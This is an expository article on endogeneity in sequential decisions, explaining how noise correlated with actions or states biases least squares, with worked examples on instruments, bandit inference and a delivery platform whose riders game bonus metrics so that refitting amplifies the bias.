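# Endogeneity in sequential decisions: when noise correlated with actions or states biases least squares

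## Least squares, noise, and data collected by a deployed policy

Endogeneity arises when an explanatory variable is correlated with the part of the outcome that a model leaves unexplained. Economists first encountered it in markets, where price and quantity determine each other, but it also arises in sequential decisions. A firm, a hospital or an automatic controller observes a state, such as the number of users this month, and uses a rule, called a policy, to choose an action, such as a price or a dose. Later, someone fits a model to the recorded states, actions and outcomes, and uses it to guide the next round of actions. The policy therefore determines part of the data. If the actions are correlated with the unexplained part of the outcome, the fitted model has errors that more data does not correct.

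### What least squares estimates

Ordinary least squares (OLS) is the standard way to fit such a model. Suppose the outcome y depends on one explanatory variable, or regressor, x:

y = c + θ*x + ε

Here c is a constant, θ* is the true coefficient and ε (epsilon) is the noise, meaning everything that affects y apart from x. OLS picks the constant and the slope that minimise the sum of squared prediction errors. With one regressor, the minimising slope is the sample covariance of x and y divided by the sample variance of x. Now put the equation for y into that covariance. The constant drops out, the term θ*x contributes θ* times the variance of x, and the noise contributes its own covariance with x. As the number of observations grows, the sample quantities settle at their population values, and the estimate approaches

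θ* + Cov(x, ε) / Var(x)

If x and ε are uncorrelated, x is called exogenous. The second term is then zero and OLS is consistent, meaning that the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. If they are correlated, x is endogenous and the second term remains however large the sample is. Suppose the true coefficient is 2 and the second term is 0.5. A hundred observations might give an estimate of 2.5 with a standard error of 0.2, and ten thousand would give 2.5 with a standard error of 0.02. The true value is 2.5 standard errors from the first estimate and 25 from the second, so the larger sample gives stronger evidence against the true value.

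This bias cannot be detected from the fit itself, because minimising squared errors makes the residuals uncorrelated with x in the sample even when the true noise is correlated with x. The fitted line still forecasts y well as long as the same process chooses x, but it fails when a policy uses its slope to choose x.

With several regressors, the OLS estimate is (X′X)⁻¹X′y, where the matrix X has one row per observation and the vector y holds the outcomes. Substituting y = Xθ* + ε gives θ* + (X′X)⁻¹X′ε. A regressor that is correlated with the noise can also bias the coefficients of regressors that aren't. For example, suppose two regressors each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. If the first has a covariance of 0.3 with the noise and the second has none, the first coefficient comes out 0.4 too high and the second 0.2 too low.

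The covariance has a few common sources. The best known is an omitted variable. Hot weather raises both the price and the sales of ice cream, so if a regression of sales on price leaves out the weather, the estimated effect of price includes some of the weather's effect. Measurement error in the regressor pulls the slope towards zero. If a thermometer's errors have the same variance as the temperature, the estimated effect of temperature is half the true one. Errors in recording the outcome don't bias the slope unless they are correlated with the regressor. Simultaneity means that each variable affects the other, as when police reduce crime and cities send more police where crime is high. If the functional form is wrong, the curvature that a straight line misses ends up in the noise. For example, a line fitted to y = x² has a slope of 1 if the points are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but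 3 if they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, so a policy that moves the data along the curve changes the estimated slope.

Li, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Asymptotic Theory for IV-Based Reinforcement Learning with Potential Endogeneity*, name these four sources and add selection, where the data systematically leave out some cases. They ask what happens to such errors when the analyst's estimates also determine what data are collected next.

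### Actions that depend on past data

When a policy learns from the data it collects, its observations depend on one another, but that dependence alone does not produce the error term derived above.

Economists call noise weakly exogenous if it has mean zero given everything known when the action is chosen, including the action. Strict exogeneity would also require the noise to be unrelated to future regressors. No learning policy satisfies that, because today's noise affects today's outcome, which affects tomorrow's action. Under weak exogeneity, OLS can still be consistent. In a regression without a constant, the error of the estimate is the sum of xε divided by the sum of x². Each term in the numerator has mean zero given what came before, so positive and negative terms tend to cancel. The numerator therefore grows roughly like the square root of the denominator, and the ratio shrinks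 as the denominator grows.

With several regressors, the data must also vary enough in every direction. Lai and Wei (1982) gave the classical conditions in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, in terms of the eigenvalues of X′X. The smallest eigenvalue, which measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least, must grow without limit and faster than the logarithm of the largest. According to Hu and Ljung's *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, most researchers through the 1970s believed that growth without limit was sufficient. A policy can easily violate both conditions. If a firm always sets its action to twice the state, the two columns of X are proportional, the smallest eigenvalue is zero, and no amount of data can separate the effect of the action from that of the state.

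Hu and Ljung also worked out how much noise with a non-zero mean OLS can tolerate. The squared error of the estimate is at most of the order of

(log of the largest eigenvalue + sum of the squared disturbances) / smallest eigenvalue

In one simulation, a disturbance of size 1 affected only observations 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and the estimates still converged. If a disturbance of that size affects every observation, its sum of squares grows as fast as the smallest eigenvalue does in ordinary data, so the bound no longer goes to zero.

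Consistency describes the limit of infinite data, so a consistent estimator can still be biased on a finite sample collected adaptively. For example, if we score a fair coin 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and toss it a second time only when the first toss is heads, the average score is 0 half the time, 0.5 a quarter of the time and 1 a quarter of the time. Its expected value is therefore 0.375, below the true mean of 0.5. The bias is downward because only a high first score is averaged with a second toss.

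Bandit algorithms sample in much this way. They choose repeatedly among options, called arms, and try to minimize regret, the reward lost over time compared with always taking the best arm. Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size of the resulting bias for a family of such algorithms, including UCB1, which adds a bonus for having few trials to each arm's average reward so far and picks the arm with the highest total. An arm's sample average is biased downward as an estimate of its true mean reward. The bias is negligible for a single best arm and small relative to the standard error for an inferior arm. When several arms tie for best, however, the bias measured in standard errors shrinks only like 1/√(log T), where T is the number of rounds.

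Wang and colleagues give an example with three tied arms and 1,000 rounds. A one-sided test of whether an arm is worse than a stated value, run at the 5% level, rejects a true hypothesis about 6.8% of the time. With ten times as many rounds, the rate is still about 6.6%. Two-sided tests are much less affected because the errors in the two tails cancel. More exploration, meaning more actions taken in order to learn, reduces the bias but also lowers reward. Halving the bias roughly quadruples the regret.

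The estimates may also fail to follow a normal distribution, which the usual confidence intervals assume. A sufficient condition for normality, which also goes back to Lai and Wei, is stability, meaning that the share of trials each arm receives settles at a predictable value. When two arms are equally good, that share can differ from run to run. Halder, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Bandits using Regularization*, proved that an algorithm that guarantees regret below a constant times √T cannot satisfy their version of the condition. Their modified algorithm satisfies it, with somewhat more regret. Estimates that are normal in the limit can still converge slowly. Fan, Tan and Wei (2025), in *Statistical Inference under Adaptive Sampling with LinUCB*, studied a relative of UCB1 that chooses from a continuous range of actions. Its estimates are normal in the limit, but their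 error shrinks like T to the power −1/4, compared with −1/2 for independent data. Halving the error therefore takes about sixteen times the data instead of four.

Mikusheva and Sølvsten (2023), in *Linear Regression with Weak Exogeneity*, showed that even under weak exogeneity, OLS can be inconsistent when the number of regressors grows in proportion to the number of observations. To isolate one regressor's effect, OLS uses the whole sample to subtract the part of that regressor that the others predict. This mixes values from different dates, so a regressor that was unrelated to the current noise becomes related to it. In simulations with 200 quarters of American macroeconomic data, the bias reached about half a standard deviation with 25 regressors and a full standard deviation with 50. A policy model with dozens of inputs and a short history may have the same problem.

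These errors fade with few regressors and enough variation, but an endogenous regressor needs a different remedy. A common correction for adaptive data weights each observation by one over the probability that the policy would take that action. Li and colleagues point out that the literature on this correction addresses bias from uneven sampling of actions, not from biased measurements of the reward. If the error in the recorded rewards is related to the action, reweighting does not remove it.

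### Noise the action responds to, and noise it produces

A policy's action can be correlated with the noise because the policy reacts to something the analyst does not record. For example, a shopkeeper might cut prices because a holiday is coming. Sales rise partly because of the holiday, but if the data omit the holiday, the regression attributes the whole rise to the discount.

*Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Cannot Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities* (Bray, Sanders and Stamatopoulos, 2024) gives that kind of timing as an example of what might go wrong in grocery data, and reports a large experiment that shows how far off estimates from such data can be. A Midwestern grocery chain set 389,890 random prices on 409 products in 82 stores over 35 weeks, while 34 control stores priced as usual. The average price elasticity, the percentage change in sales for a 1% rise in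 price, was −0.34 when estimated from the random prices and −1.97 when estimated from ordinary prices in the control stores over the same period. A 10% price cut would raise sales by about 3% according to the first estimate and about 20% according to the second. Before the experiment, ordinary prices in the test stores had given −2.05, so a difference between the two groups of stores does not explain the gap.

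Reviewers of a 2026 version, *Observational Price Variation in Scanner Data Does Not Reproduce Experimental Price Elasticities*, questioned the interpretation. One, Roemheld, objected that the experimental figures imply profit opportunities far larger than the industry's margins. An anonymous reviewer suggested that some of the gap may come from fitting too rigid a demand curve. The experiment is good evidence that ordinary and random price changes give very different estimates, but weaker evidence about how much of the difference comes from managers' timing.

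Randomising the action removes this kind of correlation, since a coin toss cannot react to a holiday. It does nothing when the action itself produces the noise. Suppose a company pays a bonus of size a for good customer ratings. The bonus improves the service by θ*a, but it also leads workers to press customers for high marks, which adds ba to the ratings without any improvement. The recorded outcome is

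y = θ*a + ba + v

where v is ordinary noise. The part of the outcome that does not reflect better service is ba + v, and its covariance with a, divided by the variance of a, is b. This holds however the company chooses a. If it sets bonuses by lottery, the regression returns θ* + b, and a bigger lottery returns the same number more precisely.

That number is the correct effect of the bonus on ratings, but not on service, which is what the company wants to buy. The company cannot separate b from θ* using the ratings alone. Exploration does not solve this problem, because the lottery is already a form of exploration. Li and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its policy by trial and error. If the recorded rewards are biased, what the program learns from its experiments is biased too.

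### Instruments and two-stage least squares

When nobody can randomise the action, something else may already have varied it at random, or nearly so. An instrumental variable, or instrument, is a variable z that affects the endogenous regressor and is uncorrelated with the noise. In 1928 the economist Philip Wright used rainfall as an instrument to study the butter market, because rainfall affected the supply of butter, through grass and milk, but not the demand for it.

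The algebra is short. Take the covariance of z with both sides of the equation for y:

Cov(z, y) = θ* Cov(z, x) + Cov(z, ε)

If the last term is zero, the ratio Cov(z, y) / Cov(z, x) equals θ*. For example, suppose a seller's sales are y = 60 − 3x + ε, where x is the price and ε is a demand shock of −4 or +4. The seller sees the shock and charges more when demand is high. In some weeks a supplier adds a surcharge of z = 2 for reasons unrelated to demand, and the seller passes it on. In other weeks z = 0. The price is x = 10 + z + ε/4, and the four combinations of z and ε are equally common.

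| Surcharge z | Demand shock ε | Price x | Sales y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 9 | 29 |
| 0 | +4 | 11 | 31 |
| 2 | −4 | 11 | 23 |
| 2 | +4 | 13 | 25 |

The covariance of price and sales is −2 and the variance of price is 2, so OLS gives a slope of −1, while the true slope is −3. By the limit formula, the bias of 2 is the covariance of price and shock, which is 4, divided by the variance of price. Comparing weeks with and without the surcharge gives the true slope. With the surcharge, the average price is 12 instead of 10 and average sales are 24 instead of 30, so the ratio of the changes is −6/2 = −3.

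Two-stage least squares (2SLS) computes the same estimate with two regressions and extends to several instruments. The first stage regresses the price on the surcharge and keeps the fitted prices, here 10 and 12. The second stage regresses sales on the fitted prices, which are uncorrelated with the demand shock, and the slope is again −3.

If the instrument z is correlated with the noise ε, the error of the estimate is Cov(z, ε) / Cov(z, x). A weak instrument, one that barely moves x, makes this error larger because the denominator is small. With Cov(z, ε) at 0.1, the error is 0.1 when Cov(z, x) is 1, but 2 when Cov(z, x) is 0.05, which is as bad as OLS in the example. The analyst cannot check Cov(z, ε) directly because ε is unobserved.

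Bray and colleagues tried economists' usual instruments for grocery prices, including prices elsewhere in the chain, past prices, raw input prices and wholesale prices. None convincingly brought the elasticity estimates into line with the experiment. All but the wholesale prices gave elasticities below −1, as basic pricing theory predicts for a profitable seller, so a plausible estimate was poor evidence that the instrument was valid.

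Noise that the action produces is even harder to handle. In the bonus example, any instrument z that raises the bonus also inflates the ratings, so the instrument ratio is θ* + b, the same as OLS. An instrument can help only if it changes the regressor without changing the average of the noise the action produces. This is impossible when the noise is proportional to the regressor, but possible in principle when the two depend on the action differently, for instance when the regressor is the action times the state and the noise depends only on the action.

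### Refitting on the policy's own data

So far the policy has stayed fixed while the data accumulated. In practice a firm fits the model, changes its policy, collects new data and fits again. Let g(θ) be the long-run estimate from data that the policy built on θ generates. By the OLS limit formula,

g(θ) = θ* + Cov(x, ε) / Var(x)

with both moments computed under that policy. The difference g(θ) − θ* is the one-shot bias, the error for a policy held fixed. Refitting applies g again and again: an estimate θ₀ leads to g(θ₀), then to g(g(θ₀)), and so on. If the regressors are exogenous under every policy, g always returns θ* and refitting is harmless.

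A fixed point is an estimate θ for which g(θ) = θ. When the firm refits at a fixed point, it gets the same estimate back, and its records contain no sign of an error even if the estimate is far from θ*. Li and colleagues use the name reinforcement bias for the bias that repeated adjustment of the policy creates. Earlier work by three of them used the name self-fulfilling bias for a related effect in contextual bandits with biased reward records. In a contextual bandit, the learner observes features before choosing each arm, and its choices do not affect later features.

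Whether refitting reaches a fixed point depends on the slope of g there. Each round multiplies a small deviation from the fixed point by roughly that slope, so the fixed point is stable if the slope is less than 1 in absolute value, and deviations grow if it is greater than 1. The simplest case is a straight line, g(θ) = θ* + bθ, whose fixed point is θ*/(1 − b). The table uses θ* = 1 and starts the firm at the true value.

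| Slope b | Successive estimates | Fixed point | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 2 | The error grows, then settles |
| −0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 | 0.67 | The estimate alternates and settles |
| 1.2 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | −5 | The estimate runs away |
| −1.2 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49 | 0.45 | The swings grow |

With a slope of 0.5, the one-shot bias at the true value is 0.5, and refitting doubles it. With a slope of −0.5, refitting reduces the size of the error from 0.5 to 0.33, so feedback between estimates and data does not always increase the error.

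Computer scientists study a more general version of this loop, called performative prediction, in which a model's predictions change the population it predicts. Perdomo and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Their convergence theorem, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) restates, is related to the slope condition. Retraining converges to a single stable model, though not necessarily the best one to deploy, if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. How weakly they must respond depends on how sharply curved and how smooth the loss function is.

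There may also be no fixed point if the data change abruptly with the estimate, as *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows with an example. If deploying an estimate of 0.5 or less produces data that yield a new estimate of 1, and deploying one above 0.5 produces data that yield 0, refitting alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

The results above assume each fit uses only the newest data. If a firm instead pools its whole history, its estimate moves less each round, because the newest data are a shrinking share of the sample. Swings that would otherwise grow, like those in the last row of the table, then tend to die out. A slope above 1 still pushes the estimate away from the fixed point, but more slowly.

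## Noise tied to the action: a delivery platform that sets rider bonuses

The straight-line map in the last section multiplied the firm's error by a fixed but unexplained slope at every refit. Li and colleagues derive such a slope from a model of a delivery platform that pays its riders bonuses. They first posted the paper as *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and have since revised and retitled it.

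*Forced volatility* (2026), a study of rapid-delivery workers, found that incentives make up about a quarter of weekly earnings on average. Incentives can also change behaviour in ways that a platform's performance figures miss. Xinhua's *From algorithms to social protection* (2026) describes Chinese riders choosing between stopping at a red light and delivering late, which could cost them money. Platforms have since reduced or dropped many lateness penalties, and an app in Suzhou now adds time spent at red lights to the delivery window. Before such changes, a rider who ran a red light and arrived on time would have looked like a success in the delivery records.

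In Li and colleagues' model, the records are wrong because riders game the measure that determines their bonus.

### The model and the first estimate

Each month the platform observes its number of users, S, and chooses the strength of the bonus, A. Its true reward is

θ*SA − A²/2

The first term is the benefit of better service, which is larger when there are more users. The second is the cost of the bonus. The marginal benefit of raising A is θ*S and the marginal cost is A, so the best bonus is θ*S. The platform doesn't know θ*, so it pays θ_pol S, where θ_pol is its current estimate of θ*.

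The recorded reward also contains noise with mean βA², where β measures how strongly riders game the system, for example by marking an order as delivered before reaching the door. This inflation would grow with the square of the bonus if a larger bonus both tempted more riders to cheat and led each of them to cheat more. The bonus costs A²/2, so the average inflation is 2β times the cost. At β = 0.1 the false gains average a fifth of what the platform spends on bonuses, and at β = 0.5 they average the full amount.

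To estimate θ*, the platform adds the known cost A²/2 back to the recorded reward and regresses the result on SA, without a constant. The quantity on the left of that regression is

θ*SA + βA² + v

where v is ordinary noise with mean zero. Because the platform has been paying A = θ_pol S, the term A² is exactly θ_pol times SA. Substituting this gives

(θ* + βθ_pol)SA + v

so the estimate approaches θ* + βθ_pol. The regression fits well, since only ordinary noise is left over. Adding A² as a second regressor would not help, because under the platform's own policy it is proportional to SA.

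If the platform started with the correct value, θ_pol = θ*, its first estimate would be too high by βθ*, the one-shot bias.

### What refitting does

The platform now pays a bonus based on the new estimate, collects another round of data and fits again. Starting from θ*, the successive estimates are

θ*, θ*(1 + β), θ*(1 + β + β²), θ*(1 + β + β² + β³), …

If β is between −1 and 1, this series converges to θ*/(1 − β), the fixed point of the straight-line map with slope β.

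Li and colleagues use θ* = 0.25 and β = 0.5, which gives estimates of 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, 0.469 and so on towards 0.5. The table adds the rewards these estimates imply if the number of users stays at 100 (in thousands, say) and each round is long enough for ordinary noise to average out.

| Estimate in use | Bonus | True reward | Forecast of recorded reward | Recorded reward | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
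| 0.25 | 25 | 312.5 | 312.5 | 625 | 0.375 |
| 0.375 | 37.5 | 234.4 | 703.1 | 937.5 | 0.4375 |
| 0.4375 | 43.75 | 136.7 | 957.0 | 1,093.8 | 0.469 |
| 0.469 | 46.9 | 73.2 | 1,098.6 | 1,171.9 | 0.484 |
| 0.5 (limit) | 50 | 0 | 1,250 | 1,250 | 0.5 |

Recorded reward doubles while true reward falls to zero. In every round before the limit, recorded reward exceeds the forecast, which a manager would probably take as a sign that bonuses are working. At the limit, the forecast matches recorded reward exactly.

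*Stable but Wrong* (2026) describes a related pattern in an experiment that trained a program to control a simulated hopping robot and added a persistent bias to its rewards. The robot's true performance declined, but training showed no numerical breakdown. The robot's policy was still changing when the experimenters measured it, whereas the platform's policy settles down. A platform that waits for its estimates to stop changing before relying on them will therefore rely on the worst estimate.

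The total bias at the limit is βθ*/(1 − β). It splits into the one-shot bias and the part that refitting adds:

βθ*/(1 − β) = βθ* + β²θ*/(1 − β)

With Li and colleagues' numbers, where β = 0.5, the one-shot part and the addition from refitting are each 0.125. At β = 0.1 the one-shot part is 0.025 and refitting adds only 0.003, so refitting matters mainly when gaming is strong. The paper uses "R-bias", short for reinforcement bias, both for the total and for the addition alone. Anyone quoting an R-bias from it has to check which is meant, because at β = 0.5 the total is twice the addition.

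If the platform pools old and new data, its estimates still converge to 0.5, but more slowly. When it gives equal weight to the observations from its first two rounds, its third estimate is about 0.418 instead of 0.4375.

The error grows because the model assumes that gaming adds an amount proportional to A². If the amount were proportional to A instead, with 100 users and inflation of 12.5A, the first estimate would still be 0.375, and so would the second, because the inflation per unit of bonus would no longer depend on the size of the bonus. Refitting would then add nothing to the one-shot bias. It makes the bias worse only if gaming grows faster than the bonus, and whether that happens on a real platform is an empirical question.

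### Strong gaming, and inflation below zero

At β = 1 the series has no limit, because each refit adds another 0.25 to the estimate, giving 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and so on. When β is above 1, the steps grow, as they did with the slope of 1.2 in the last section. In practice a budget cap would stop the bonus from rising. The platform would then keep paying the maximum bonus, even though estimates from its records would still suggest a higher one.

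β can also be negative, if stronger bonuses make the records understate the benefit. Between −1 and 0, refitting then reduces the one-shot error, as it did with the slope of −0.5 in the last section. At β = −1 the first refit gives an estimate of zero. The platform stops paying bonuses, and since SA is then zero in every observation, it has nothing from which to estimate θ* again.

### When bonuses bring in users

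In the example so far, the bonus has no effect on later months. If better service attracts customers, this month's bonus raises next month's S, and a platform that plans ahead should pay more than θS. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* tabulates the bias for different strengths of this effect. With β = 0.5, the bias is 0.25 when bonuses do not affect future users and rises to 0.362 as the effect gets stronger. Li and colleagues give no formula for these cases.

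The regression algebra suggests that the bias rises because the bonus per user, A/S, rises. Without a constant, the bias is β times a weighted average of A/S, whatever policy produced the data. A platform that pays bonuses partly to attract customers pays more per user, which leads to more gaming per user. If the figures in the table come from this regression, a bias of 0.362 corresponds to a bonus of about 0.72 per user, compared with 0.5 when the platform ignores the future.

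A second effect works in the same direction. A platform that overestimates θ* also overestimates the value of each additional user, so it pays more to attract users. An increase in the estimate then raises the bonus per user by more than it would if the platform considered only the current month. Repeated refitting could therefore make the estimate diverge at some value of β below 1.

### How much reward the error costs

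The harm from an estimate that is twice the true value depends on how sensitive the reward is to the bonus. The following calculation is an addition to Li and colleagues' analysis and covers only the case in which bonuses do not affect future users.

If the platform pays θS, its true reward is

θ*θS² − θ²S²/2 = [θ*² − (θ − θ*)²] S²/2

The most it can earn is θ*²S²/2, when θ = θ*. Dividing the shortfall by this maximum, the share of attainable reward lost is ((θ − θ*)/θ*)². At the limit of refitting, θ exceeds θ* by a proportion β/(1 − β), so the share lost is

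(β/(1 − β))²

At β = 0.1 the loss is about 1%. Near the optimum, a bonus that is slightly too high costs little because most of the extra spending still buys better service. The loss rises to about 6% at β = 0.2, 25% at β = 1/3, and 100% of what the platform could have earned at β = 0.5. If the platform had stopped after a single refit from the true value, it would have lost β², or 25% at β = 0.5, so three quarters of the loss in the numerical example comes from the later refits.

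When β is between 0.5 and 1, the estimates still converge, but the platform would do better to pay no bonus. At β = 0.6, it eventually pays 2.5 times the best bonus, and its true reward is negative. Whether the estimates converge is therefore a poor guide to whether the policy is worth using.

The platform loses about 11% when β = −0.5 but 100% when β = 0.5. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) reports an asymmetry in the same direction for language models trained on rewards they estimate themselves, where over-rewarding was more harmful than under-rewarding.

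### Why randomising the bonuses does not help

A natural response is that the platform learned badly because it only ever tried the bonus it thought best. Suppose instead that it sets bonuses at random for a while, and fits the recorded reward with a model flexible enough to get it exactly right at every combination of S and A. This derivation is also an addition to the paper. The average recorded reward is

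θ*SA − A²/2 + βA² = θ*SA − (1/2 − β)A²

and for β below 0.5 the bonus that maximises it is

θ*S/(1 − 2β)

This is further from the best bonus, θ*S, than the θ*S/(1 − β) that the refitting platform reaches.

| β | Refitting: bonus relative to best | Reward lost | Randomising: bonus relative to best | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 11% | 0.5 | 25% |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1% | 1.25 | 6% |
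| 0.2 | 1.25 | 6% | 1.67 | 44% |
| 0.25 | 1.33 | 11% | 2 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | no maximum | no limit |

The randomising platform earns less true reward because its model captures the recorded reward more accurately. Total inflation is βA², which averages βA per unit of bonus, but one more unit adds 2βA. The refitting platform's simple model captures the average, so the platform settles where A = θ*S + βA. The randomising platform's flexible model captures the effect of one more unit, so the platform chooses A = θ*S + 2βA. With 100 users, θ* = 0.25 and β = 0.2, the randomising platform's recorded reward is about 521 and the refitting platform's is about 488, but their true rewards are about 174 and 293.

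Randomising the bonus while keeping the simple model doesn't remove the bias either. The estimate no longer depends on the platform's earlier estimates, so refitting doesn't change the bias, but the choice of bonuses in the lottery does. With 100 users and β = 0.5, a constant bonus of 25 gives a bias of 0.125. A lottery that pays either 20 or 30 gives 0.135, and one that pays either 0 or 50 gives 0.25, although the average bonus is 25 in all three cases. The bias grows with the spread because larger bonuses count for more in the regression and attract the most gaming.

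*On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a more general result for REINFORCE, an algorithm that runs a policy many times and adjusts it in the direction that appears to raise the average reward. If the recorded reward is biased, the estimated direction includes the policy's effect on that bias. Averaging over more runs reduces the random error but does not change this effect. The effect is zero only where a small change in the policy leaves the total bias the same, so adding a constant to every reward over a fixed number of steps is harmless. In the rider model, the bias changes by 2βA for each unit of bonus, and this term misleads the flexible learner.

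Exploration can preserve options without showing which is right. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies policies rewarded for self-consistency, meaning agreement among their own answers. Exploration kept more correct answers among those the policies produced, but the paper offers no way to correct a wrong majority.

### What randomised bonuses can reveal

Random bonuses are more useful to a platform that knows the form of the true benefit. Suppose θ* = 0.25, β = 0.5 and there are 100 users, as before, and the platform tries bonuses of 20 and 30. After it adds back the cost, the average recorded benefit is 700 at a bonus of 20 and 1,200 at 30, which is 35 and 40 per unit of bonus. If service improves in proportion to the bonus, the true benefit per unit is constant, so the rise of 5 over 10 units gives β = 0.5. Extending the line back to a bonus of zero gives 25 per unit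 across 100 users, or θ* = 0.25. The platform can then pay the best bonus.

This all assumes that the true benefit is proportional to the bonus. If larger bonuses brought more than proportional improvements, perhaps because having enough riders allows shorter routes, the platform would see the same 35 and 40 and mistake a real gain for gaming. To tell the two apart, it would need other evidence, such as an audit of a random sample of deliveries that measures the service customers received. Li and colleagues' remedy is to build an instrument into the learning algorithm.

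Real platforms have good reason to randomise, since their ordinary records can mislead in the opposite direction. *Adversarial Counterfactual Environment Model Learning* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a food-delivery platform whose staff raised courier allowances when couriers were scarce. A standard model fitted to the records predicted that larger allowances would reduce the supply of couriers, so a planner who believed it would have cancelled every allowance. The error came from how staff chose the allowances, and random assignment removes that source of bias. Chen and colleagues corrected for it with a different training method and checked the result against randomised trials. They then tested a new allowance policy in six cities, where supply rose by 0.14 to 1.63 percentage points.

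Engineers at the American delivery company DoorDash faced the same problem with "peak pay", extra money for couriers at busy times. Feng, Liao and Xie (2026), in *Supercharging DoorDash logistics through causal ML and joint optimization*, write that a model fitted to ordinary records would have shown delivery quality getting worse as peak pay rose, because the company adds peak pay when couriers are short. To avoid this, they ran a small experiment that paid some couriers a dollar more and others a dollar less, so that the savings covered the increases. They used the results to estimate how peak pay affects the hours couriers work. A conventional prediction model then converts the resulting change in how busy couriers are into a change in delivery time.

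The experiment removes the error that comes from paying more when couriers are short. However, the system minimises delivery time, which Feng and colleagues chose as a proxy for how many orders customers place in the long term. They report that tests of the whole system improved delivery quality and reduced cost, and they do not report any gaming. But if higher pay led couriers to save minutes in ways that customers disliked, the saving would look like a benefit in an experiment that measured only courier hours and delivery time. Feng and colleagues also force the estimated effect of peak pay on courier hours to be positive. This rules out the false conclusion that bonuses do harm, but it does not prevent the error in Li and colleagues' model, where the estimated effect has the right sign but is too large.

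## Noise tied to the state: the same platform, and states measured with error

Rider gaming adds noise that grows with the bonus. Other noise depends on the number of users, not the riders. For example, a platform with more users attracts more restaurants, and the wider choice raises the value of orders whatever the riders earn. If the platform's model omits this effect, the regression attributes the gain to the bonus.

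Li and colleagues treat this case in a footnote. The true reward is still θ*SA − A²/2, where S is the number of users and A is the bonus, and the bonus does not affect future users. The recorded reward now contains noise with mean βS². As before, the platform pays A = θ_pol S, adds the cost back and regresses the result on SA. The quantity on the left of the regression is

θ*SA + βS² + v

Under this policy SA equals θ_pol S², so S² is SA divided by θ_pol. Substituting this gives

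(θ* + β/θ_pol)SA + v

and the estimate approaches θ* + β/θ_pol. With gaming, the bias was β times θ_pol. Here it is β divided by θ_pol, because a lower bonus spreads the same extra reward over fewer units of bonus.

A fixed point satisfies θ = θ* + β/θ, or θ² − θ*θ − β = 0. For positive β, the positive solution exceeds θ* by

(√(θ*² + 4β) − θ*)/2

The table uses θ* = 0.25, β = 0.1 and 100 users, and starts the platform at the true value.

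| Estimate in use | True reward | Forecast of recorded reward | Recorded reward | Next estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 312.5 | 312.5 | 1,312.5 | 0.65 |
| 0.65 | −487.5 | 2,112.5 | 512.5 | 0.404 |
| 0.404 | 194.2 | 815.5 | 1,194.2 | 0.498 |
| 0.498 | 5.9 | 1,238.1 | 1,005.9 | 0.451 |
| 0.451 | 110.6 | 1,016.8 | 1,110.6 | 0.472 |
| 0.465 (limit) | 81.3 | 1,081.3 | 1,081.3 | 0.465 |

The estimates swing above and below 0.465 before settling. The slope of the refitting map at the fixed point is −β/θ², or −0.46 here, so each deviation is a little less than half the previous one and has the opposite sign. For any positive β this slope lies between −1 and 0, and the estimates converge from any positive starting value.

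Recorded reward exceeds true reward by 1,000 in every row, so a manager who ignored the model and compared average recorded rewards would correctly conclude that the first bonus was best. With gaming, the same comparison favoured the worst bonus.

### Whether refitting makes the bias worse

Li and colleagues say that reinforcement bias worsens ordinary endogeneity. That is true of gaming when β is between 0 and 1, but the formula in their footnote gives a case where it is false. The comparison below adds to their analysis.

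For positive β, refitting shrinks the bias because an estimate that is too high leads to a larger bonus, which makes the next bias smaller. At β = 0.1, the one-shot bias at the best policy is β/θ* = 0.40, while the bias at the fixed point is 0.215. The difference grows with β, and at β = 1 the two biases are 4 and 0.88. A platform that refitted once and stopped would be worse off than one that kept refitting. At β = 0.1, its shortfall after one refit is about 2.6 times the most it could have earned, compared with 74% of that maximum at the fixed point.

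This depends on the bonus the platform starts with. If it initially paid four times the best bonus, θ_pol would be 1 and the one-shot bias would be only 0.1. Refitting would then raise the bias to 0.215.

For negative β, refitting makes the bias worse. β might be negative if kitchens slow down when there are many users, which lowers recorded reward whatever the bonus. At β = −0.01, the estimates starting from 0.25 are 0.21, 0.202, 0.201, approaching 0.2. The one-shot bias is −0.04 and the final bias is −0.05. A second fixed point, at 0.05, is unstable. A platform that starts with an estimate slightly below 0.05 gets lower and lower estimates until one is zero or negative, and then stops paying bonuses.

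If β is below −θ*²/4, which is about −0.0156 here, the quantity under the square root is negative and no fixed point exists. At β = −0.02, successive refits starting from 0.25 give estimates of 0.17, 0.132, 0.099, 0.048 and −0.169. The first is a third too low, and the fifth implies that bonuses do harm. The platform then stops paying bonuses and, as with gaming at β = −1, cannot estimate θ* again.

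### Why this noise is easier to remove

For a given number of users, βS² adds the same amount to the recorded reward for every bonus, so it cancels when the platform compares two bonuses. Suppose the platform has 100 users and assigns bonuses of 20 and 30 at random. After it adds back the cost, the average recorded benefit is 1,500 at a bonus of 20 and 1,750 at 30. The difference is 25 per unit of bonus, and dividing by 100 users gives θ* = 0.25, the true value. In the gaming example, the same comparison gave 0.5. A flexible model that fits recorded reward exactly therefore leads to the best bonus here, whereas with gaming it led to a worse bonus than the simple model did.

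Randomising the bonus barely reduces the bias if the platform still regresses on SA alone. The bias is 0.40 with a constant bonus of 25 and 0.385 with a lottery between 20 and 30. To separate the effect of SA from that of S², the platform has to both randomise the bonus and include S² as a regressor.

Including S² without varying the bonus doesn't work either, because under the fixed policy S² is proportional to SA, as A² was with gaming. The regression can recover only the combination θ* + β/θ_pol.

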